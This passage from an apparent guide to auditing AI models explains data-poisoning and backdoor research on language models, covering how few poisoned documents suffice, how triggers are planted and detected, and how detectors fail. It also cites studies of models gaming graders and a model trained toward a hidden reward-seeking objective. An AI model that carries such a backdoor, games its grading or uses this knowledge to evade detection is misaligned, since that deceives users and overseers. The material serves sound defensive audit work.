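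Models trained without poisoned data are the control. If poisoned models give harmful answers to 12% of triggered prompts and clean models to 10%, the poison accounts for only 2 of the 12 percentage points.

Side effects need a control as well. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, to obey harmful requests that contained three Latin-sounding words. In the version they examined most closely, 100 of the 1,000 fine-tuning records were poisoned, and the model complied with 96% of the triggered requests. They also tested its ordinary abilities, with 100 questions of each type:

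| | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Hard science questions, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Questions about everyday physical tasks, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless questions that sound harmful, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model lost 20 points on easy science questions, but the model fine-tuned without poison (the middle column) lost 45, partly because it became worse at replying with just the letter of the right option. Without that control, an auditor would blame the poison for the 20-point loss. The control was not a perfect match, since Souly and colleagues suspect that the poisoned dataset was more varied. A closer control would keep every poisoned record but remove the trigger and correct the answer. The rise in refusals from 29% to 39% might be a side effect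 of the poison, but with 100 questions and one model of each kind, it could also be chance.

Training involves chance, for instance in the order in which a model sees the data. If a dose of poisoned data plants a backdoor in half of all training runs, a test with one run has an even chance of missing the effect, while a test with three runs has a one-in-eight chance. Asking one model another 1,000 questions doesn't help, because every question tests the same run. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, they added runs at the doses where results varied most.

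### 250 documents or 0.00016%

In their pre-training experiment, Souly and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model size, amount of training text and number of poisoned documents. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights. To detect gibberish, they used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200.

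The attack using those 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models. The documents made up 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so comparing percentages instead of counts would make the largest model look about 20 times as vulnerable.

How serious the risk looks depends greatly on whether the poison is measured as a percentage of the data or as a number of documents. Earlier researchers had poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data. For the largest model in this experiment, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the same average length, whereas one person could publish 250. Growing datasets dilute the poison, which makes an attack harder if its success depends on the percentage. If success depends on the count, an attack becomes easier as datasets grow, because the attacker has more places to put the same 250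 documents.

The number of poisoned records needed still depends on the attack and the training settings. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned records, whether the dataset had 1,000 records or 100,000. But in the smallest dataset, changing the learning rate, which controls how much each example alters the weights, changed the number needed from 20 to 90. An auditor should therefore use the developer's training settings.

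### Choosing what to divide by

For some attacks, the percentage of poisoned data may be the better measure. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. This 0.001% change increased harmful content by 4.8%. NYU Langone reports that the most popular open medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models.

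The 4.8% increase is hard to interpret without a baseline. If clean models gave harmful answers 5% of the time, an increase of 4.8 percentage points would raise the rate to 9.8%, but a relative increase of 4.8% would raise it to only about 5.2%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose, but a clean model would have made some of those errors too. It also reports that the poisoned models produced more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

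Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a version of Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, costing less than $100 to generate. This assumes that the poisoned share of the training data has to stay the same. If the number of poisoned articles matters instead, 2,000 might be enough. Which one matters may depend on the attack. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger phrase, so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor. False articles about vaccines, however, are contradicted by accurate ones, and a larger dataset contains more accurate ones. Testing this would require repeating the medical experiment with the same 2,000 articles and different amounts of clean text.

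The team also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a database of medical facts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the filter caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. In a hospital where harmful answers are rarer than in the test, a larger share of the answers it flagged would be harmless.

Percentages can also mislead when the poison affects only a small part of the dataset. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small network to recognise six types of vehicle from street recordings, then relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars. This changed 0.5% of the roughly 9,600 recordings, but about 26% of the truck recordings used for training. The poisoned models classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

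Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect poisoning here because trucks make up less than 3% of the recordings, so even misclassifying every truck would lower it by less than 3 points. A model that always answered "car" would score about 84%. Comparing the clean and poisoned models separately on each type of vehicle is a better test.

Dahme's figures also need caution. If the clean model had recognised nearly every truck, the poisoned models' failure to recognise them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, yet accuracy didn't change. Perhaps the clean model was already bad at recognising trucks, or the poisoned models improved on other vehicles. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 39 trucks. The highest dose supposedly relabelled 192 trucks, but the training set had only about 182.

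### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference to the effect of a fixed amount of poisoned data, but Clarke and colleagues found cases in which the poisoned data barely worked until they added clean data.

Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pick up traits from another copy of itself through seemingly unrelated output, an effect called subliminal learning. They fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists and then asked it ordinary questions. It never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. They then repeated the training with another 100,000 lists added, which the model had written for users with other names or no name, without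 the instruction to answer in German. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Longer training doesn't explain the difference. When the model trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as in the largest mixture, it still never answered in German. When it trained on 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

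Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, and the model links German to the task. An ordinary question doesn't involve the task, so the model answers in English. The clean lists show the task without the German trait, which leaves the name as the better clue. A simple formula gives the share of the trait, $L$, that appears when an ordinary prompt mentions Michael:

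$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean records resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned records alone give

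$$L = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3 + 30} \approx 0.03$$

Adding 100,000 closely matching clean records reduces the 30 to 0.015, so $L$ rises to about 0.76. Adding unrelated records ($q = 0$) leaves $L$ at 0.03. This fits the experiment, where replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to the corner of each and labelled them all "7". A small image classifier trained on these, along with correctly labelled images of other digits, misclassified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%.

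In a test closer to real safety concerns, the poisoned records were examples of a model gaming its grading under a prompt to care only about passing. After training on these records alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under that prompt were misaligned (harmful or hostile). When clean examples made up 80% of the training data, the rate under that prompt rose to 15.7%, but the rate under a normal prompt stayed near the original model's.

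In one series with 30,000 number lists in total, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were. An auditor who trains a model on a suspect dataset alone and finds nothing therefore hasn't shown that the dataset is safe. The auditor should mix it with the data the developer plans to use, in several proportions.

### From small models to large ones

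Auditors run these experiments on small models because training a leading model dozens of times is too expensive. Tests on small models can show that an effect exists and, if they cover several sizes, whether it grows or shrinks with model size. The constant count from 600 million to 13 billion weights is better evidence about larger models than a single result at 13 billion, but applying it to the largest models is still an extrapolation. Results can differ even between two small models. Gemma-3-4b-it, the other language model Clarke and colleagues tested, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

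Training after the poisoning may matter more than model size. Souly and colleagues took a version of GPT-3.5-turbo that switched to German after a trigger and trained it on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. Similar training cut the rate almost to zero in a poisoned open model with 6.9 billion weights. But they also cite research in which backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models. An experiment on a small model can overstate the danger if it omits the later training, or understate it if small models lose their backdoors more easily. The most informative experiment puts the small model through every stage of training that the product will have.

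### A guarantee from voting

Experiments test only the attacks that researchers think of. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a training method whose guarantee covers every attack up to a certain size. The developer divides the data into, say, 100 parts with no records in common, trains a separate model on each part, and lets the models vote. Each record is assigned to a part based only on its content, so adding a record doesn't move any others.

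Suppose 70 models vote that a scan shows a tumour and 30 vote that it doesn't. An attacker then inserts $r$ records. Each one enters a single part and can affect only the model trained on that part. At worst, it turns one vote for a tumour into a vote against. The vote becomes $70 - r$ to $30 + r$, and the original answer still wins if

$$70 - r > 30 + r, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r < 20$$

Inserting any 19 records therefore cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. Inserting 20 could produce a tie, and the tie-break might change the answer. Altering a record is equivalent to removing one and inserting another, which can affect two models, so the guarantee covers only nine altered records. It also requires repeatable training, so that a model changes only when its own data does.

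The guarantee also applies to poison already in the training data. If an attacker inserted 19 records before the developer trained the models, and the vote is 70 to 30, the answer would have been the same without those records, though it could still be wrong.

The main drawback of dividing the training data among many models is lower accuracy, because each model learns from less data. On a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, 50 models voting together were right 70% of the time, but 1,000 models, with about 50 photographs each, were right only 45% of the time. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained 16 slimmed-down models in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model, but the 16 models took about six to eight times as long to classify images.

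The guarantee assumes that a single record can change a model's vote, which is very pessimistic given that 100 poisoned documents failed in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 inserted records would take at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates the worst case from white-box information for attackers who change only labels.

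Chatbots pose a further problem because each word depends on the words before it. A guarantee about the tenth word fails if the attacker can change the first. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend the method to sequences of words. They also calculate a minimum number of training records that an attacker would have to change to make the model produce a particular harmful phrase. This is often more useful than guaranteeing the exact wording, because advice on cleaning a kitchen counter, for example, can safely begin in many ways as long as it doesn't recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. In one test, they guaranteed a model's commands to other software against changes to up to 0.5% of the dataset. Answering is still slow, because many models have to run for every reply.

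### Chatbots and the Pravda network

An outside auditor of a commercial chatbot usually has no clean version to compare it with. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of their answers. The test used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, and the chatbots included ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to The Decoder.

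According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network's 150 sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project had warned in an earlier report that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

Critics reply that gaps in the available sources explain much of the problem. If reliable outlets have never covered an obscure claim, a chatbot that searches for it will find mainly the sites that spread it. Lawfare describes how these "data voids" can lead chatbots to reinforce falsehoods inadvertently, though it treats the Pravda network as a deliberate attempt to corrupt chatbots. The critics think reliable reporting on neglected subjects would help more than warnings about hostile manipulation.

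Both explanations can be true, since a propagandist can fill a gap on purpose, and NewsGuard's figure doesn't distinguish between them. The figure also comes from questions about claims the network was known to have spread, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter such claims.

An auditor could compare how often chatbots repeat obscure false claims and ones that reliable outlets have debunked. If chatbots repeat false claims mainly because reliable coverage is missing, they should repeat the obscure ones much more often. The auditor could also ask each question with web search on, with search off, and with the network's sites blocked from the results. If a claim appears with search on but disappears when the auditor blocks those sites, the chatbot was getting it from them. If it remains with search off, the chatbot probably learned it in training, though perhaps from the Russian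 outlets that the network copies.

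## Inspecting a finished model for planted behaviour

A hospital that builds its chatbot on a free model can usually download the weights but not the training data, so its auditor has to look for a backdoor in the model itself.

There are two main ways to inspect a finished model for planted behaviour. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces that a backdoor leaves in the model's weights. Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, uses the model's behaviour to work out an input that activates the backdoor. The largest test of each method was in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme calls a backdoor a "Trojan". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods and results.

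### Statistics of the weights

Weight analysis usually starts with a collection of reference models, some clean and some with known backdoors. A program calculates summary figures for each layer of each model, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and a classifier learns which figures tend to indicate a backdoor. The auditor then calculates the same figures for the suspect model, and the classifier scores how likely it is to have a backdoor. The method is fast and requires no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. But the reference models have to resemble the suspect one, and somebody has to train them.

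Two networks can behave identically even if their internal units are in a different order, which makes them hard to compare weight by weight. Sorting the weights in each layer by size helps. In one test on small image classifiers, it raised a backdoor detector's AUC (area under the curve) from 0.54 to 0.87. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

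If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the auditor can subtract the public model's weights and examine only the changes. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection much easier. The method assumes the public model is clean, because subtraction would also remove any backdoor already in it.

One variant can work without reference models. In the last layer of an image classifier, each possible answer has its own row of weights. If a trigger makes every image come out as "speed limit 80", that answer has to accept a much wider range of images than the others, and its weights tend to add up to an unusually large number. A team at the University of California San Diego checked for this with Dixon's Q-test:

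$$Q = \frac{\text{gap between the largest sum and the next}}{\text{gap between the largest sum and the smallest}}$$

Suppose a classifier recognises six signs and the sums are 10, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 20. Then $Q = 7/10 = 0.7$, which is above 0.625, the usual 5% threshold for six values. The test is designed to detect a single outlier, so it could miss a backdoor with several target answers.

Weight analysis gets harder as models grow. In a larger model, a backdoor can be spread across more weights, with only a tiny change to each. Larger models also produce more summary figures, so the classifier needs more reference models to learn from.

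### Reconstructing the trigger

To reconstruct a trigger for an image classifier, the auditor takes some clean images and picks an answer $t$ that an attacker might want. A program lays a patch over the images and adjusts it little by little until the model gives that answer for all of them. In symbols, it looks for the pattern $p$ and the mask $m$ (which marks where the pattern covers the image) that minimise

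$$\text{average error of } f\big((1-m)\,x + m\,p\big) \text{ against } t \;+\; \lambda \times \text{size of } m$$

where $x$ is a clean image, $f$ is the model and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise a large patch. The auditor repeats this for every possible answer. Almost any answer is reachable with a big enough patch, so the warning sign is an answer that needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

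This requires some clean inputs and a list of possible target answers, but no clean reference model. It also assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. One TrojAI team showed how an attacker can train a backdoor to evade this kind of gradual search.

Existing scanners needed about 50 hours to search a model that locates several objects in a picture, but TrojAI allowed ten minutes. A team led from Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds by discarding unlikely combinations of object and target early.

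Text poses another problem, because a program can't adjust a word slightly as it can a pixel. The Purdue team therefore inserted a blend of all the words in the model's vocabulary, adjusted the proportions, and gradually forced the blend towards a single word.

For large language models, the team searched for the planted output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model recite a fixed sentence, the model has learned that each word of the sentence follows the one before. Given the first word, it will often continue the sentence even without the trigger. The team's scanner, BAIT, therefore tries every item in the model's vocabulary as a first word after a set of harmless prompts, and checks whether the model continues with the same words at an unusually high probability. This works only if the planted output is more or less fixed, so it doesn't work for a backdoor that makes a model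 write different insecure code each time.

### How the methods did in TrojAI

The programme's testers, led by the US standards institute NIST, built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. They published some of the models for practice and kept the rest secret. Teams submitted their detectors as finished software, which NIST ran on its own machines without an internet connection, so the teams could not examine the test models by hand. A second secret set let NIST check whether anyone had tuned a detector to the first through repeated submissions.

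These are AUC scores from rounds in which Reese and colleagues report both kinds of method:

| Models tested | Weight statistics | Trigger reconstruction and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents crossing a maze with lava | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The same task with random layouts | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of hostile network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

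The first row shows the clearest advantage for reconstruction. In the maze rounds, the method in the right-hand column measured how each part of the agent's view affected its decisions, rather than reconstructing a trigger. In the example Reese and colleagues show, nothing in the view steered the trojaned agent away from the lava.

Detectors often failed on models unlike those they were built for. NIST took detectors from three rounds of image classification and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. One team's detector did well in its own round and poorly in both of the others, even though the task was the same. Teams also had to do substantial new work to move from images to text. The maze method was among the exceptions, scoring an AUC of 0.98 on the random layouts without any adjustment. An auditor should still treat a detector's published score as applying only to the models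 it was tested on, and try the detector on models like the suspect one before relying on it.

### Trojans that nobody planted

A model can acquire something like a backdoor by accident. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". In their example, a model that sorts aerial photographs has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army that knew this could disguise its base as a school by building a pitch there.

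Natural trojans can cause false alarms, because a search for a trigger may find one of these shortcuts instead. To see how serious this was, testers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory searched for effective patches on both clean and trojaned models that classified traffic signs. On the trojaned models, the search often rediscovered the planted trigger. The other patches worked about equally well on clean and trojaned models. None of the small ones placed on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The testers concluded that natural trojans had probably not distorted the programme's scores, though a patch that works 80% of the time could still be dangerous on a road.

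The strength of a trigger is therefore one clue to whether somebody planted it. The Purdue team also checked whether the patch merely supplies the features that normally distinguish the two classes. A patch that turns a 30 sign into an 80 by closing up the left side of the 3 relies on the real difference between the signs, so it is much less suspicious than a yellow square that has the same effect.

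### The verdict on large language models

In the programme's detection round for large language models, the top four teams all had a perfect AUC of 1.00. Reese and colleagues, however, call these models a "security crisis" and say that the range of possible inputs and newer kinds of trigger make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

The perfect scores come from a very small and fairly easy test. It had 12 models, all fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chatbot, and the triggers and planted outputs were fixed strings of words. If six of the 12 were clean, a detector could correctly clear all six and still have a false alarm rate as high as 39%. Every trigger also had to work more than 95% of the time. When testers tried the four winning detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was no better than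 guessing. An attacker whose trigger will reach thousands of users may be satisfied with one that works half the time.

The pessimistic verdict is mainly about triggers that the round did not include, such as an abstract topic or the course of a conversation. It seems too pessimistic for fixed phrases with fixed outputs, since BAIT also did well on another 110 models that the Purdue team had fine-tuned itself.

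### Searching for a known danger

An auditor may not know the trigger but may know which behaviour to look for, such as a chatbot dropping its safety rules on command. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested how much this knowledge helps an auditor who has the model's weights but no training data and no clean model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored models from six chatbots with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The planted behaviours were obeying harmful requests, labelling harmful messages "safe", answering in a very negative tone, and disparaging one named person. The triggers included the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027" and a writing style full of Gen-Z slang.

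Gradient-based searches, which adjust a string step by step to bring out the planted behaviour, never found the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues did better with a simpler method. They added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

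But the researchers always added the planted trigger to the candidates themselves, alongside about 24,000 random items from the model's vocabulary. They also inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The test therefore shows that an auditor can often recognise the trigger among thousands of other strings, but not that the auditor would have thought to include it.

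Testing every possible single-word trigger is manageable. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 items, so testing all of them would take roughly five times as long as testing 24,000. Longer triggers are much harder to test exhaustively, even when they have only two items and are thus shorter than "The year is 2027". There are 576 million ordered pairs of 24,000 items, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would require more than 86 billion answers.

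Triggers based on a concept may be easier to find. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to different references to Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the behaviour, in up to 97% of prompts. An auditor who tried a few well-known politicians would have noticed a problem. The backdoor that disparaged one person had no trigger phrase, so an auditor would have had to suspect that this person was the target.

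Even with the trigger on the list, a high score can be misleading. In one poisoned model whose job was to label messages as safe or harmful, 97% of random strings made it call harmful messages safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was not evidence that it had been planted. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to manipulate is itself a warning sign. It is certainly a reason not to deploy the model, but the cause could be weak safety training rather than poisoning.

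To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they looked inside the models. They measured how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusing. For each candidate $c$, they calculated

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\text{strength of the effect with } c \text{ in the prompt}}{\text{strength of the effect without it}}$$

Planted triggers, unlike most jailbreaks, tended to have a low ratio, as if they bypassed the refusal mechanism. Keeping only the candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the misleading strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper's description of the method gives a cutoff of 0.70, so an auditor using this test should first calibrate the cutoff on other models.

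*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a way to look for a trigger without having to guess it. Language models memorise some of their training text, so the method extracts poisoned examples from the model itself. According to Hughes and colleagues, it assumes that the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt, and doesn't extend to triggers that vary in position.

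### Comparing a model with its original

Some poisoning needs no trigger phrase because a whole type of task sets it off. For example, a model might mention a certain company whenever someone asks for a poem and otherwise behave normally. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tests for this by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. The method needs only the two models' outputs, including the probabilities of the most likely next words.

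Their method first finds the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. It gives both models the same text and compares their probabilities for the next word. Suppose the original is equally likely to continue with "tree" or "bird", while the fine-tuned model chooses "bird" 90% of the time. The difference is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average of the two entropies, the same calculation that separates disagreement from indecision in tests of moral dilemmas:

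$$H(0.7) - \frac{H(0.5) + H(0.9)}{2} \approx 0.88 - 0.73 = 0.15$$

Two identical models would score 0. The method averages this score over many words and up to 30 prompts for each of 141 tasks, then keeps the three highest-scoring tasks.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model too, so the second stage looks at what the models write. It collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks. If a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's, the method reports poisoning.

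Sun and colleagues tested this method on 108 poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In 53 of them, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task, and the method identified the right task for 45 of these. It raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models. One of the attacks it missed made the model mention birds in 92% of its verses, but the original model also wrote about birds, so the word didn't count as new.

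The method usually misses the poisoning unless the auditor's list of tasks includes the target task. When Sun and colleagues removed the target task from the 141, the method classed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. When they skipped the first stage and ran the more thorough second stage on all 141 tasks, it wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because each extra task adds another chance of a false alarm.

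### Blind audit games

In a blind audit game, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. For a game in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to do whatever the model believed its training's scoring system would reward, even when users wouldn't want it. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Three of the four teams worked out the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

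The game was a more realistic test than a contest between detectors, because the teams had no list of triggers or target behaviours to choose from. But it involved only one model, and the teams knew there was something to find. It also doesn't show how well an auditor would do with only the weights, which is all the hospital's auditor has.

### Why most alarms may be false

Backdoors are probably rare among real models, and this makes alarms much less reliable than a detector's test scores suggest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models:

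| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 expected alarms are real, or about 15%. In general, if a share $b$ of models have backdoors, and the detector catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the clean ones,

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + a\,(1-b)}$$

In a test like TrojAI, where about half of the models have backdoors, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. The AUC doesn't reflect this change in the share of real alarms, because it doesn't depend on how common backdoors are.

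The false alarm rate matters most, and small tests measure it imprecisely. Sun and colleagues found one false alarm in 30 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. If 1% of models were poisoned and the method caught 85% of those, between about 5% and 90% of its alarms would be real, depending on the true false alarm rate.

Running a second detector on the flagged models helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates, it should flag about 8 of the 9 backdoored models and 2 or 3 of the 49 or 50 clean ones, so about 77% of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. But a natural trojan that fooled the first detector may well fool a second one that works in a similar way. One TrojAI team suggested screening models quickly by their weights and then trying to reconstruct a trigger for the suspicious ones. This order is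 sensible because a trigger lets other people reproduce the backdoor's behaviour, which they can't learn from a score based on weights.

The probability of a backdoor after an alarm also depends on how likely the auditor thought one was beforehand. If an insider's warning leads the auditor to estimate a 20% chance of a backdoor, an alarm from the same detector raises that estimate to about 82%.

### What a clean scan means

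In the example with 1,000 models, a model that raises no alarm has about a 0.1% chance of having a backdoor, down from 1%. The 0.1% figure is correct only if the detector catches 90% of all backdoors. If only half of real backdoors resemble the ones in the detector's tests, and it misses all the others, it catches 45% overall, and a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 0.6%.

An auditor can check how well a scan works on a given model by planting harmless backdoors in copies of it. A colleague should choose the triggers and keep them secret, so that the auditor's list of candidate triggers includes them only if the auditor would have tried them anyway. If the scan finds all 20 planted backdoors, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of backdoors of that kind.

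The auditor of the hospital's chatbot could then report that a search tried each item in this version's vocabulary, one at a time, at the start and end of 150 prompts, and found none that made it obey harmful requests. The auditor could add that the same search found all 20 backdoors planted in copies of the chatbot. These results would not rule out longer triggers, or a chatbot that recommends one company's drug whenever a patient mentions back pain. None of the methods tested so far would justify saying that the model has no backdoor.

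## Writing the audit report

The hospital's managers see only the auditor's account of the search for a backdoor. To judge a statement such as "we found no backdoor", they need to know what the auditor searched, what access the auditor had, who paid for the work, and how often the same search misses backdoors planted to test it.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out a template for reporting audits, based on a review of 25 papers and interviews with 10 experts. An audit card is a structured statement of who audited what, how, with what access and under what conditions. It can be a separate document or part of a longer report. They then checked 20 reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, against the template. For each part of the card, a report scored 0 if it gave no information, 1 if it gave a little and 2 if it covered it thoroughly.

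| Part of the card | What the reader should learn | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications | Why the auditor chose these tests and measures | 1.10 |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the tests to predict behaviour in real use | 0.56 |
| Limitations | Which conclusions the evidence can't support | 1.30 |
| Auditor | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | The version and parts tested, the purpose, and the changes that would make the findings out of date | 1.25 |
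| Method | How the tests worked and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | What the auditors could see, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditors, their conflicts of interest, and any contract terms that restricted them | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and where readers can send corrections | 1.10 |

The score of 0.35 for access means that seven reports gave a little information and 13 gave none. Only three reports, all from developers, gave any information on integrity, and it was mostly about people hired to do the same tasks as the model for comparison. The seven reports from outside testers, such as METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, all scored 0 for integrity. Conflicts of interest matter most in those reports, because readers trust them for their independence. None of the 20 reports specified what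 would make its findings out of date.

These scores measure how well an audit is reported, not the quality of the audit itself. A report earns full marks for review even if nobody reviewed it, as long as the auditors disclose this and explain why. An excellent audit can score badly if the auditors describe it poorly, though a reader has no way to tell such an audit from a careless one. A full card doesn't prove that its contents are true.

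Auditors may leave out information about integrity and access partly because few people ask for it. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies and found that eight called for disclosures about integrity and only two for disclosures about access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* would add the level of assurance, the auditor's reservations, recommendations for fixing any problems, and a list of what the auditor did not examine and why. If the chatbot's supplier refused to show the auditor its training data, the hospital should learn that from the report. The supplier should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, and the final record should include its objections and the auditor's replies.

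Two of the ten experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers are short of time and often skim these reports. The summary is therefore the most important place to avoid overclaiming.

### A finding about bias

A bias report should give the number of people in each group and the number selected, because readers can't work out the uncertainty from a ratio alone. It should also state how the auditor determined people's groups, how many people had no recorded group, what cutoff the tool used, and what result the auditor had decided in advance to count as a failure. Galdon Clavell recommends starting with both the difference between two groups' rates and their ratio. Selection rates of 50% and 45% have the same ratio as rates of 2% and 1.8%, but the first gap leaves many more people without an interview. For a matched-input test, readers also need the prompt, the full list of names, and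 the number of pairs that favoured each group.

For the hiring log with 700 applicants, a finding might read:

> Between January and June 2026, version 3.2 of the tool advanced 200 of 400 applicants from group A (50%) and 90 of 200 from group B (45%). B's rate was 0.90 times A's (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.08), above the threshold of 0.8 in the audit plan. Another 100 applicants did not state their group, and the tool advanced 45 of them. Depending on which groups they belong to, the true ratio among these applicants could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.25. We did not test whether the tool's decisions were correct or whether changing an applicant's name would change them.

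The sentence "The tool passed the four-fifths rule and is free of bias" would overclaim. The measured ratio is above 0.8, but because of chance and the missing data, the true ratio could be below 0.8. Even a ratio of exactly 1.00 in a huge log would not show that the tool is free of bias, because the tool could still reject more good applicants from one group than from the other. The results also don't support the claim that the tool discriminates against group B, because the confidence interval includes 1.00.

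### A finding about moral dilemmas

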